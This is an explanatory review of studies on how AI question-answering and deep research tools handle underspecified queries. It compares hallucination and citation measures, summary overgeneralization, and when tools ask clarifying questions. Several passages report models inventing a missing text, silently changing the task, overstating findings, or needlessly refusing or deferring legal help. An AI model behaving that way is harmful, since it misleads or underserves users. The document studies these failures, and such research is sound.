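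The researchers generated six paraphrases of each query and had GPT-4o answer them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it differed too much from the expected answer, based on a score that combined a language model's assessment with two measures of text overlap. They labeled a query "safe" if none of its six answers were hallucinations, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

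In Watson and colleagues' main model, lack of specificity had the largest effect of the features associated with higher risk. It multiplied the odds of a query being in a higher-risk category by 2.38, with the other features held constant. For example, if a specific query had a 20% chance of being risky, a similar but unspecific one would have a chance of about 37%. This estimate does not adjust for differences between the collections, but the association remained when they made that adjustment.

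This association doesn't show that the missing detail caused the errors. Vague questions may concern harder subjects or come from people who know less about them. The researchers tried to compare queries that were otherwise similar, but they describe the result as "quasi-causal evidence" at best. Sadi and colleagues' paired test is stronger evidence of cause because it compares versions of the same question.

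The study's definition of hallucination may also explain part of the association, since some of the errors may be correct answers to a different reading of the question. An underspecified question can have several valid answers, but most collections list only the one the question writer intended. An answer of "28 days" would count as a hallucination if the expected answer was "17 days", even though the handbook supports both.

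When GPT-4o had to take its answer from a passage, the risk was low and barely changed with the length of the question, which is encouraging for questions about documents. The risk rose sharply with length when the model had to write its own answer rather than choose from options or extract text. The passage questions all came from one collection, SQuAD, in which each question was written about a particular paragraph. The model was given that paragraph, so it did not have to choose between several sections or editions of a handbook.

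### The missing tests on contracts and policies

Much of this evidence comes from models answering without documents. Sadi and colleagues excluded questions tied to a passage, and Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle left out passages even for collections that have them. Perçin and colleagues tested complete RAG tools, but with rewordings meant to keep the original meaning.

Wen and colleagues tested deep research agents by removing or blurring one key detail of a query at a time and scoring the answers against everything the full query required. Removing a scope term or replacing a technical term with a vaguer one significantly lowered the average score for most combinations of agent and question collection, but did not significantly change citation accuracy. Scores fell further when more details were missing.

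Some agents also depended more than others on a complete query. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, two fairly small models trained for research tasks, beat GPT-5.4 with search tools on full queries, but their performance appeared to drop more when details were missing. A ranking of tools based on complete questions may therefore mislead people who often leave out details. Because these agents chose what to search for and read, the experiment can't show how missing details would affect answers about a fixed set of documents.

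Evidence from legal tools is much thinner. Vals AI (2025) found more mixed results on legal research questions that specified the sources to consult vaguely or not at all. It did not ask the same questions with the sources clearly specified, so these questions may have been harder for other reasons.

The finance experiments keep the source material fixed, but FinInteract selected questions that were hard to guess, and Yadav and colleagues set out to show how failures arise rather than measure how common they are. None of these studies removes a single scope term from ordinary questions about a fixed contract or workplace policy and repeats each version enough times to measure chance variation. So nobody can yet reliably estimate how often leaving out "part-time" would lead an employee to the wrong leave figure.

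## Answers that are well sourced but answer a different question

An answer about a document can fail by misstating the document, or by describing it correctly but answering a question the user didn't mean to ask. Faithfulness to the source is how far the documents support the answer's claims, and fidelity to the question is how far the answer addresses what the user meant.

Suppose the part-time employee wants their own figure but types "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" The table gives four possible answers.

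| Answer | Does the handbook support it? | Does it address what the employee meant? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time staff get 17 days in 2026. | Yes | Yes |
| Full-time staff get 28 days in 2026. | Yes | No |
| Part-time staff get 20 days in 2026. | No | Yes, but the figure is wrong |
| Full-time staff get 30 days in 2026. | No | No |

Researchers often check separately whether the sources support an answer and whether the answer is correct. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) uses a language model for its automatic checks and prints the instructions. For the faithfulness check, the model receives the retrieved passages and the answer, and judges whether at least one passage supports each factual claim. It doesn't receive the question, so a supported answer such as "Full-time staff get 28 days in 2026" passes whatever the employee asked. For the correctness check, the model receives the question,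 a reference answer and the tool's answer. If the employee works part-time, this check would catch the mistake only if the person who wrote the reference answer knew that.

### Several meanings of "prompt fidelity"

The phrase "prompt fidelity" has no settled meaning. In image generation, it means how well a picture matches its description. *DreamBooth* (2022), a method for producing new pictures of a particular subject, measures it as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the prompt. *Proxy-Tuning* (2025) uses the same measure.

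daily.dev's *Prompt Fidelity*, a summary of a Towards Data Science essay, defines prompt fidelity as how much of a request an AI agent can verify with data instead of inferring. Each requirement counts for −log₂(p) bits, where p is the share of items that meet it, so more selective requirements count for more. Suppose a user asks for cheerful songs from the 1970s, and one song in eight is from that decade (3 bits) and one in two is cheerful (1 bit). An agent with data on dates but not on mood could verify three of the four bits, or 75%. The essay's own example is Spotify's playlist agent, which it says often verifies only 25% of the requirements.

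*Prompt Minimization* (2026) studies deliberately shortening prompts and uses "fidelity" to mean that the shorter prompt still produces much the same output. Fidelity is measured by text similarity, which may miss nuances, a limitation noted in the paper. "Part-time staff get 17 days" and "Full-time staff get 28 days" are worded similarly, so such a score could understate a serious change.

The image and agent measures both start from the prompt as typed, so a requirement the user left out can't lower the score. In *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) uses "intent fidelity" to mean something closer to fidelity to the question, which is whether an output's content matches what the user specified in a full prompt, even if the model received a shorter one. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* proposes a measure of the gap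 between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, and points out that there is no agreed way to measure it.

### Removing details from research questions

The best evidence that fidelity can fall while faithfulness stays the same comes from UNDERSPEC-DR. In these October 2026 experiments, Wen and colleagues gave deep research agents full and shortened versions of the same queries.

The questions all call for long answers and came from three collections, ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. A language model rewrote each question in up to four ways. It removed limits of scope, replaced technical terms with vaguer words, removed preferences about the answer, or did all three. Many questions lacked some of these details, so this produced 1,922 shortened queries. Two of the researchers checked them, revising 6% to sound more natural and 8% to make the technical terms suitably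 vague.

To check whether the shortened queries were realistic, the team applied the same method to queries from its logs of real users. GPT-4o then tried to distinguish the shortened versions from the users' own first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the style is fairly convincing. But the experiment may remove more than a typical user leaves out, because the instruction was to "remove any explicit scope limitations", and a question that named both a place and a period could lose both.

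Three agents answered the queries: DR Tulu, Tongyi-DR, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Each could make at most 15 tool calls per query. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every answer on how well it covered what the full query required. The effect of a missing detail is:

change in score = the average of S(answer to q′, q) − S(answer to q, q)

Here q is the full query, q′ is the shortened one, and S(a, q) is the score of answer a against the full query.

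The table gives the average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. A dagger (†) marks a statistically significant fall.

| Collection | Agent | Full query | No preferences | No scope | Vaguer terms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5† | 56.5† | 29.4† |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6† | 46.6† | 44.9† | 21.5† |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3† | 68.1† | 62.4† | 33.4† |
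| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8† | 30.8† |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7† |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7† | 39.5 | 20.7† |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1† | 40.7† | 35.8† | 25.8† |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9† | 32.5† | 21.4† |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3† | 39.0† | 35.0† | 25.9† |

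Removing scope and making terms vaguer each lowered the score significantly in seven of the nine rows, while removing preferences did so in only four. The differences between columns are approximate, because each row has a single full-query average but only some of the questions have shortened versions. The significance tests compare the same questions in both forms, so they don't have this problem.

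The evidence that preferences matter less is strongest for DeepResearch Bench, where 58 questions contained preferences and the average scores differ by less than 2 points. On ResearchQA the averages differ by about 8 to 11 points, but only 27 questions contained preferences, so the size of that difference is much less certain.

The agents' scores fell by between 26% and 65% when all three kinds of detail were missing. The rewriting model had to remove "all the important details" from these queries, including names, so the result applies to very vague queries rather than ones missing a single word.

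The table only partly supports Wen and colleagues' view that the specially trained agents beat GPT-5.4 on full queries but rely more on having the full query. GPT-5.4 had the highest full-query score on ScholarQA-Bench. On the other two collections, when everything was missing, it lost fewer points than at least one other system but a larger share of its full-query score than any other (65% and 45%).

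The effect also varied by question. One query asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When "a fungus" replaced the name, DR Tulu's answer included other worm-trapping fungi and structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. In a question about purifying biogas, "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced sodium hydroxide and zeolite, but the remaining words were enough for the agent to work out the subject. The answer still covered both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

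### What happened to the citations

Wen and colleagues measured faithfulness by citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. They could do this for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 on two of the collections, but not for Tongyi-DR, which doesn't give explicit citations.

| Agent | Detail missing | Precision, full query | Precision, shortened query |
|---|---|---|---|
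| DR Tulu | Scope | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| DR Tulu | All three | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Scope | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | All three | 70.9% | 68.8% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. For the queries that lost all three kinds of detail, coverage fell by a quarter or more, while precision hardly changed. A part-time employee who left out these details would get a report about as well sourced as one answering the full question, but much less useful.

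Answers to incomplete queries can be as well sourced as answers to complete ones and still be poorly sourced. Even when the query was complete, only about half of the documents DR Tulu cited supported its claims. The tests could also have missed moderate changes. GPT-5.4's precision rose by 4.7 points when preferences were missing, and that wasn't statistically significant either.

The measure covers only claims with a citation, so it can't show whether the agents made more unsupported claims that had no citation. Wen and colleagues found no sign of worse citations, but their summary that underspecification "does not lead to more hallucination" is broader than this evidence.

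### How the agents' searches changed

Wen and colleagues also looked for a possible cause by tracing where the words in the agents' search queries came from. When scope or technical terms were missing, a smaller share came from the user's query. In most cases a larger share came from no source the team could trace, which suggests that the agents relied more on what the model had learned in training. Removing preferences did not significantly change where the words came from.

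Some of this change occurs because a shorter query has fewer words for the agent to reuse. Suppose an agent correctly searches for "part-time leave 2026". The word "part-time" counts as the user's if the user typed it, but as untraced if the model guessed it. A larger untraced share therefore shows that the agent supplied more of the search terms itself, but doesn't show that those terms were wrong.

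The agents also searched more widely when all three kinds of detail were missing. They moved more often to a different aspect of the topic and less often to a narrower version of the previous search, and their last search was further in meaning from their first. This drift increased for all three agents, but for queries missing only scope or technical terms, it increased significantly only for DR Tulu.

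These wider searches brought in more new documents. But terms from those documents didn't appear more often in later searches, as they should have if the agents had learned from them what the question was about. For DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, they appeared significantly less often when everything was missing. DR Tulu did use the extra material in its final answers, citing 59.4% of the documents it retrieved for the vaguest queries, compared with 56.6% for the full ones.

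In the leave example, an agent might search for "staff leave", then statutory leave, parental leave and sick pay, and never return to the handbook's distinction between full-time and part-time staff. It would find many sources that look relevant but not the figure for part-time staff.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the missing words changed both the searches and the final writing step, which also uses the query. To separate the two, researchers could have an agent answer the shortened query using the documents it found with the full query. If coverage recovered, the searches would be the cause of the drop.

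### Does leaving words out cause hallucination?

Watson and colleagues linked a lack of specificity to hallucination. Wen and colleagues' result seems to contradict this because the two teams counted different things as errors. Watson and colleagues compared answers with an expected answer, while Wen and colleagues compared claims with the documents cited for them. An answer can therefore match its cited documents but not the expected answer.

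*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives a third definition. It uses "intent hallucination" for an answer that ignores part of the query or responds to something the query doesn't contain, even if every statement in the answer is true. In one example, the user asked for explorers from Spain who sailed around the world. GPT-4o ignored the requirement that they be from Spain and named Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal.

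*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes two of these faults. It calls an answer fabricated if it contains information that neither the retrieved passages nor outside evidence supports. If the query was ambiguous and the tool answered incorrectly when it should have declined, it calls the error an "abstention failure".

The table shows how these definitions apply to one case. A part-time employee asks only about "staff", and the tool replies "Full-time staff get 28 days in 2026", with a correct citation.

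| Measure | What it compares the answer with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision, Wen and colleagues | The cited documents | No error |
| Coverage, Wen and colleagues | The needs expressed in the full query | Low score |
| Hallucination, Watson and colleagues | The expected answer | Error if that answer is 17 |
| Intent hallucination, Hao and colleagues | The query as typed | Error, because the tool added "full-time" |
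| Fabricated content, *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* | The retrieved passages and other evidence | No error |

The studies therefore don't conflict. Leaving a word out of a question can make the answer less likely to be the one the user needed without making its citations any worse. The figure the tool gives may be real, though someone who reads that vague questions "cause hallucinations" may expect invented facts.

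Hao and colleagues' scoring method would probably miss the leave error, although their definition covers it. A language model splits the query into separate requirements, and the score is:

constraint score = 10 × (total weight of the requirements met) / (total weight of all requirements)

The requirements come from the typed query. The reply contains "staff", "paid leave", "days" and "2026", so it could score 10. Even if the employee had typed "part-time", a reply about full-time staff could meet four of five equally weighted requirements and score 8. Hao and colleagues treat that score as partial success, but the reply would be useless to this employee.

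Their results do show that a fact-check can reveal little about whether an answer meets the question's requirements. They tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on factual questions with several requirements. The best model met every requirement 57% of the time and the worst 20%. Among the answers that missed at least one requirement, between 14% and 98% were still factually accurate, depending on the model and type of question.

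Hao and colleagues found that 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's faulty answers were factually accurate, compared with 47% to 85% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. A fact-check would therefore have caught a larger share of GPT-4o's faults, which contradicts their conclusion that fact-checking works less well for larger models.

In another test, which is closer to an incomplete query, they asked models to compare or assess several texts, one of which was missing. A good response would point out the missing text, but the models gave fully satisfactory responses only 4% to 29% of the time. Some invented the missing text, and others changed the task to one they could do with the texts they had.

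### How an overall score can hide a lost detail

Peng tested whether the usual way of grading outputs detects a missing detail, using 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical writing. Each full prompt had eight parts: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how the result should feel. Peng removed each part except "what" in turn, which gave eight versions of every prompt, including the full one. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, producing 2,880 outputs.

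Another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. It then compared the output with the full prompt and gave each part 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the content matched. A weighted sum of these marks gave an intent score between 0 and 1.

Of the Chinese outputs, 25.7% received full marks overall but an intent score below 0.8, as did 58.6% of the 634 English outputs with both scores. One business analysis got 5 out of 5 although it used neither of the two methods that the full prompt specified. By Peng's measure, the models made up for a missing "who", the part most like "part-time" in the leave question, in only 15.6% of cases, compared with 55.0% for a missing "how to do it".

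The basic point is sound, since one overall score can't show which detail went missing. But the percentages are hard to interpret. The judge wasn't told which part Peng had removed when it gave the overall score, so a full score may have been fair for the prompt as typed. The judge also gave 84.7% of the Chinese outputs the maximum score, which left little room for the overall score to reflect any fault.

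Some of the low intent scores can't be the result of an omission. Of the 1,440 Chinese outputs, 180 answered full prompts. In the sample that Peng also gave to human raters, ten outputs from full prompts had an average intent score of only 0.85. If all eight parts had equal weight, losing one completely would lower the score only to 0.875, so an output below 0.8 had either lost a heavily weighted part or fallen short on others too.

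Another result is hard to reconcile with Peng's conclusion that models restore the structure of a missing part but not its content. Peng tested whether removing a part lowered the scores for structure and content. The tests supported a drop in the structure score in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the language, but a drop in the content score in only 17% of cases in Chinese, none in English and 22% in Japanese. If models usually restored the structure but not the content, removing a part should lower the content score more often than the structure score.

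The human evaluation is more convincing but small. Two raters scored 60 outputs, 25 of which had full marks from the AI judge but low intent scores. The raters gave those 25 an average of 3.12 out of 5. They were also stricter than the judge about outputs with high intent scores, which averaged 3.90. The lost detail therefore accounts for about 0.8 points of the gap between the judge's scores and the raters', and the raters' general strictness accounts for the rest. The raters' agreement on overall scores was close to chance (kappa 0.006), though they agreed better on the separate parts.

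Peng created the eight-part prompt format and co-founded a company that develops software for it, an interest the paper discloses. This does not show that the main finding is wrong, but it would be unwise to treat 25.7% or 58.6% as the rate at which ordinary evaluations miss a lost detail.

### When the answer drops a limit from the source

A tool can also leave out a limit that the document states. The handbook says that full-time staff get 28 days, and a tool may shorten this to "Staff get 28 days". The answer is then less faithful to the source and still doesn't address the question. It also omits the words "full-time", which would have shown a part-time employee that the figure didn't apply to them.

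Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models state broader conclusions than the research they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity or a specific group, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

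In one example, a trial found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. The original sentence also gave the doses and said the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the period and the other treatments, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

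Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o included one in 65 of its summaries and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 31. Across three wordings of the request, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek produced between 26 and 73 more summaries with broad conclusions per hundred than the original abstracts.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion on average. DeepSeek drew 26 more broad conclusions per hundred than the abstracts did without this instruction, and 67 more with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its increase over the abstracts falling from 11 to 4 per hundred. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

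Human experts drew broad conclusions less often than the models did. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, which specialists write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. If experts drew broad conclusions in 20% of summaries, the models would draw them in about 55%, which is less than three times as many.

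The counting rule is also strict. It counts a change from "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" as broadening the claim, though many readers would consider that change harmless. Dropping "full-time" is a much clearer error. A summary has to leave things out, so a tool that answers a narrow question from a single passage may keep more of a claim's limits than a summary does.

The models in the study date from early 2025 or before. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem may persist, though neither repeats the count. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpret scientific claims that don't say how many people they apply to. Laypeople interpreted such claims more broadly than most scientists did, and the models interpreted them more broadly still. A model that interprets "the treatment helps patients"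 so broadly may leave out a limit on which patients it helps.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used only one model and a small set of journals from one publisher, but it suggests a risk for RAG tools, which may retrieve the passage that states a result but not the one that qualifies it. The answer would then match the retrieved text but overstate the paper's findings.

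### Why checking the citations isn't enough

Checking a citation means comparing an answer with its source. If the user left "part-time" out of the question, the answer doesn't include it either, and the comparison won't reveal that the word is missing.

Suppose a full-time employee and a part-time employee both type "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" Both receive the answer "Full-time staff get 28 days", with the same citation. This is right for the full-time employee but useless to the part-time one, yet an automatic checker that receives only the query, the documents and the answer has to give both the same result. Even a better checker couldn't distinguish the two cases without more information about the user, although it could favour answers that cover both groups.

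A person who opens the citation has a better chance of noticing the mismatch, because they know their own situation. If the handbook lists both entitlements in one table, the employee will probably notice the part-time figure of 17. If the part-time rules are in another chapter, the only clue may be the word "full-time" in the quoted sentence. So it helps to check who the passage applies to, and for what period and place, as well as whether it contains the figure. Few people will do this for every citation in a report with dozens of them.

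Finding an answer in several passages doesn't show that it fits the question. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) builds test questions for which the search results contain both the right answer and a plausible wrong one that fails a condition in the question. In two of its three question sets, each of these answers must appear in at least two of the top 20 passages. A tool that picks the wrong answer in those sets can therefore cite at least two genuine passages for it.

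Some tools check scope as well as support. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes one for official rules, many of which are almost identical except for their date or the city they apply to. It labels each document by place, time and subject, and writes an answer only if the remaining evidence fits the limits in the question. Such a tool could exclude the 2025 handbook when an employee asks about 2026. But the tool takes those limits from the question, so if the employee types only "staff", the full-time figure meets all of them.

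## When a tool should ask the user what was meant

A tool that receives "How many days of paid leave do staff get in 2026?" has four main ways to reply.

| Reply | For the leave question | What a part-time employee has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Answer silently | "Staff get 28 days." | Suspect a mistake and check the handbook |
| Answer under a stated assumption | "Assuming you work full-time, you get 28 days." | Notice the assumption and ask again |
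| Give the answer for each case | "28 days if you work full-time, 17 if part-time." | Pick the figure that applies |
| Ask | "Do you work full-time or part-time?" | Answer, then read the next reply |

For this question, the best reply gives both figures, because the user doesn't have to send another message. Asking what the user meant would get a part-time employee the same figure, but it would also delay full-time staff, for whom "28 days" was already right.

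One risk is that a hurried reader will take the first figure and stop. In their fund experiments, Yadav and colleagues found that the layout of the source largely determined which plan the model gave first. In 130 of 145 answers that covered both plans of a fund, the model started with the plan in the first column of the table. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. The team didn't test whether readers act on the first figure they see.

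### Too many cases to list

Some questions have too many possible answers to list. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on errors in legal answers, gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The tenant asks "How many days do I have to file a claim?" without saying where they live.

Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three replies by hand. One gives a general deadline of 30 days, which they mark as wrong because the deadline varies by location. Another refuses to give legal advice, which avoids a false deadline but withholds help it could safely give. The reply they approve explains that the deadline depends on the location, the lease, the date of notice and where the tenant files. It offers to describe the usual steps for requesting a repair and asks for the tenant's location and the date they notified the landlord.

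The other options work badly here. Beginning the answer with "Assuming you live in Ohio" would be honest, but nothing in the question points to Ohio. Listing every case would take fifty entries for the US states alone, and more to cover different lease terms. To give this tenant a usable deadline, the tool has to ask for the missing details, though it can offer general help in the same message.

Under their scoring scheme, a reply can answer, narrow the question, ask for clarification, warn, decline or correct a false premise, and can do several of these at once. Asking earns credit when the missing fact would change the answer or determine which law applies. A reply that asks a useful question but also claims more than it can support gets only limited credit.

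The scheme also penalises needless caution. In another example, a user has lost a federal case against a private company and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have already given the facts needed for the ordinary rule, so a reply fails if it puts off discussing deadlines until a lawyer reviews the case. The pilot used 18 replies, all handwritten, so it demonstrates how to score replies but doesn't measure how often real tools choose well.

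### The argument for asking

The argument that a tool should ask rests on three premises:

- The tool can tell that something is missing.
- A wrong answer costs more than a question.
- The user can supply what is missing.

The premise about cost needs a more exact form, because a question takes up everyone's time while a wrong guess harms only the people it doesn't fit. Let p be the probability that the tool's best guess is wrong, s the probability that the user can supply the missing detail, L the harm from a wrong answer, and c the cost of a question. Asking is better than guessing silently if:

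p × s × L > c

Suppose 20% of staff work part-time, everyone knows their own contract, and a tool would otherwise give the full-time leave figure. Asking is then worthwhile if a wrong figure is more than five times as bad for the user as an extra question, which seems likely for someone about to book a holiday. But giving both figures prevents the same error without a question, so a tool should ask only when no less burdensome reply would work as well.

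### Can the tool tell that something is missing?

Su and Cardie tested this on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. Ten models answered the questions, and another model checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question. In a separate test, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows the results for five of them. The models made the judgements in the first two columns without seeing any passages.

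| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions, no passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

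Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but almost never asked the user what was meant when answering them. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing".

The models had limited ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and they called many clear questions ambiguous. Each model's accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of question, was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but its requests weren't well targeted, because it also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions.

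Eight of the ten models asked for clarification of ambiguous questions less often when they were given passages. The rate for the other two stayed the same, close to zero. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. This matters for document tools, which always supply passages.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do much better. When Yadav and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol clearly labelled fund records, neither model made silent guesses about the plan. In a harder test, eight models received a single, vaguely labelled figure that was not the one the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a wrong answer in 38 of 126 cases and mostly flagged the problem or asked in the rest. The seven other models were wrong 69% to 90% of the time. Three older models asked the user only once in 162 answers based on such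 records.

The strongest models would therefore probably notice the gap in the leave question, provided the search returned both entitlements.

### Obvious and hidden gaps

Sadi and colleagues found that models asked for clarification or declined to answer much more often, in 33.7% of cases, when a question was missing its subject. The gap is obvious in "Of which tribe was this chief?", while most ambiguous search questions read as complete. That may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies also used different models.

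Other experiments support this explanation. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of the instructions given to AI agents. Without a clear goal, the agents' task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some of them paused to ask. Without a clear constraint, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. A scope term such as "part-time" is like a constraint, because a tool can produce a finished answer without it.

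*RPCBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in requests for recommendations. Models detected the problem in 76.8% of requests that relied on information the system didn't have, but in only 10.0% of underspecified ones.

Some tests leave out questions whose ambiguity appears only in the documents. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed these and kept only questions whose wording shows that clarification is needed. The leave question would have been removed, so a model could do well on this test and still miss the ambiguity in that question.

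### How deep research agents responded

Wen and colleagues sorted the replies to their shortened research queries into three groups. The agent either asked the user a question instead of answering, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Each range in the table covers the three question collections.

| Agent | Detail missing | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
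|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Scope | 0% | 6.6–41.7% | 58.3–93.4% |
| DR Tulu | All three | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Scope | 0–1.7% | 5.2–42.9% | 57.1–93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | All three | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | Scope | 0% | 2.6–15.3% | 84.7–97.4% |
| Tongyi-DR | All three | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only the scope was missing, the agents almost never asked the user what was meant. GPT-5.4 asked much more often when all three kinds of detail were missing. This comparison is better evidence that obvious gaps prompt questions, because the agent was the same both times.

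A language model sorted the replies, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192. Failing to notice an omission wasn't always a fault, since some missing details made no difference to the answer. The study doesn't report how often the agents stated assumptions when the query was complete, so it can't show how many of these statements were responses to the missing detail.

In three of the four conditions, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because the agents chose when to state one, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may have done so mostly when the gap was severe.

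An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a severe gap lowers the score by 30 points and a mild one by 5, whether or not the agent states an assumption. Out of 100 queries of each kind, the agent states an assumption for 60 of the severe ones and 10 of the mild ones. Those 70 runs lose 26 points on average and the other 130 lose 13, even though stating an assumption had no effect.

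Researchers could measure the effect properly by telling an agent to state its assumptions for a randomly chosen half of the queries. They would also need a different score, because coverage of the full query does not measure the benefit of a warning that lets the reader spot a wrong assumption.

### Choosing what to ask

A tool can notice a gap and still ask the wrong question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested these two abilities separately on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Models judged incomplete logic problems to be complete only 0.6% of the time, but their answer options included several possible numbers of missing facts, which may have hinted that something was missing.

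The models were much worse at judging how much was missing. When a problem needed two more facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to choose which facts to ask for, no model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only modestly.

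If a question about leave names neither the type of contract nor the year, a tool that underestimates how much is missing might ask about only one of them. Asking about the contract would usually be enough, but if the tool asked only about the year, it would still have to guess between 28 and 17.

In the logic problems, models that first asked for a needed fact in their second question gathered enough information nearly as often as when they asked for one right away. The order mattered more in the medical problems, where one finding determines what to ask next. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually collected every fact.

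The tool also has to use the reply correctly. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave several models the same completed questions and answers from a guessing game, some identified the target far more reliably than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests on company filings, models rarely failed once they had the missing detail, but answered at most 28.9% of questions correctly when they had to ask for it. Wang and colleagues attribute these results both to poor questions and to a failure to update the answer afterwards.

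It isn't clear whether longer reasoning helps. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, found that it seemed to make models ask more frequent and more relevant questions in a building game. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that it could improve the programs models wrote but didn't lead them to ask more questions, and that nearly all the models asked fewer than the task required.

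### Is a wrong answer worse than a question?

People don't ask about every ambiguity. Madge and colleagues studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The builders often asked about the task but almost never about an unclear "that" or "the same thing". They usually guessed and corrected the result later. This sometimes meant a lot of rebuilding, but both players could see the mistake. A part-time employee whose AI tool wrongly answers "28 days" may not discover the mistake until after booking the holiday.

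Deep research is slow, so asking one question at the start takes little time compared with repeating the run. Wen and colleagues point out that a user who finds the omission only after reading a long report also has to work out what went wrong.

Each additional clarifying question helps less than the last. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained a programming model with different limits on how often it could ask questions. Accuracy improved as the limit rose to about one question per problem, then leveled off. With the strictest limits, the model did worse than before training.

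Ta and colleagues include these costs in their score for a whole conversation:

score = 1 if the model identifies what the user meant, otherwise 0, − cost of the model's words − penalties

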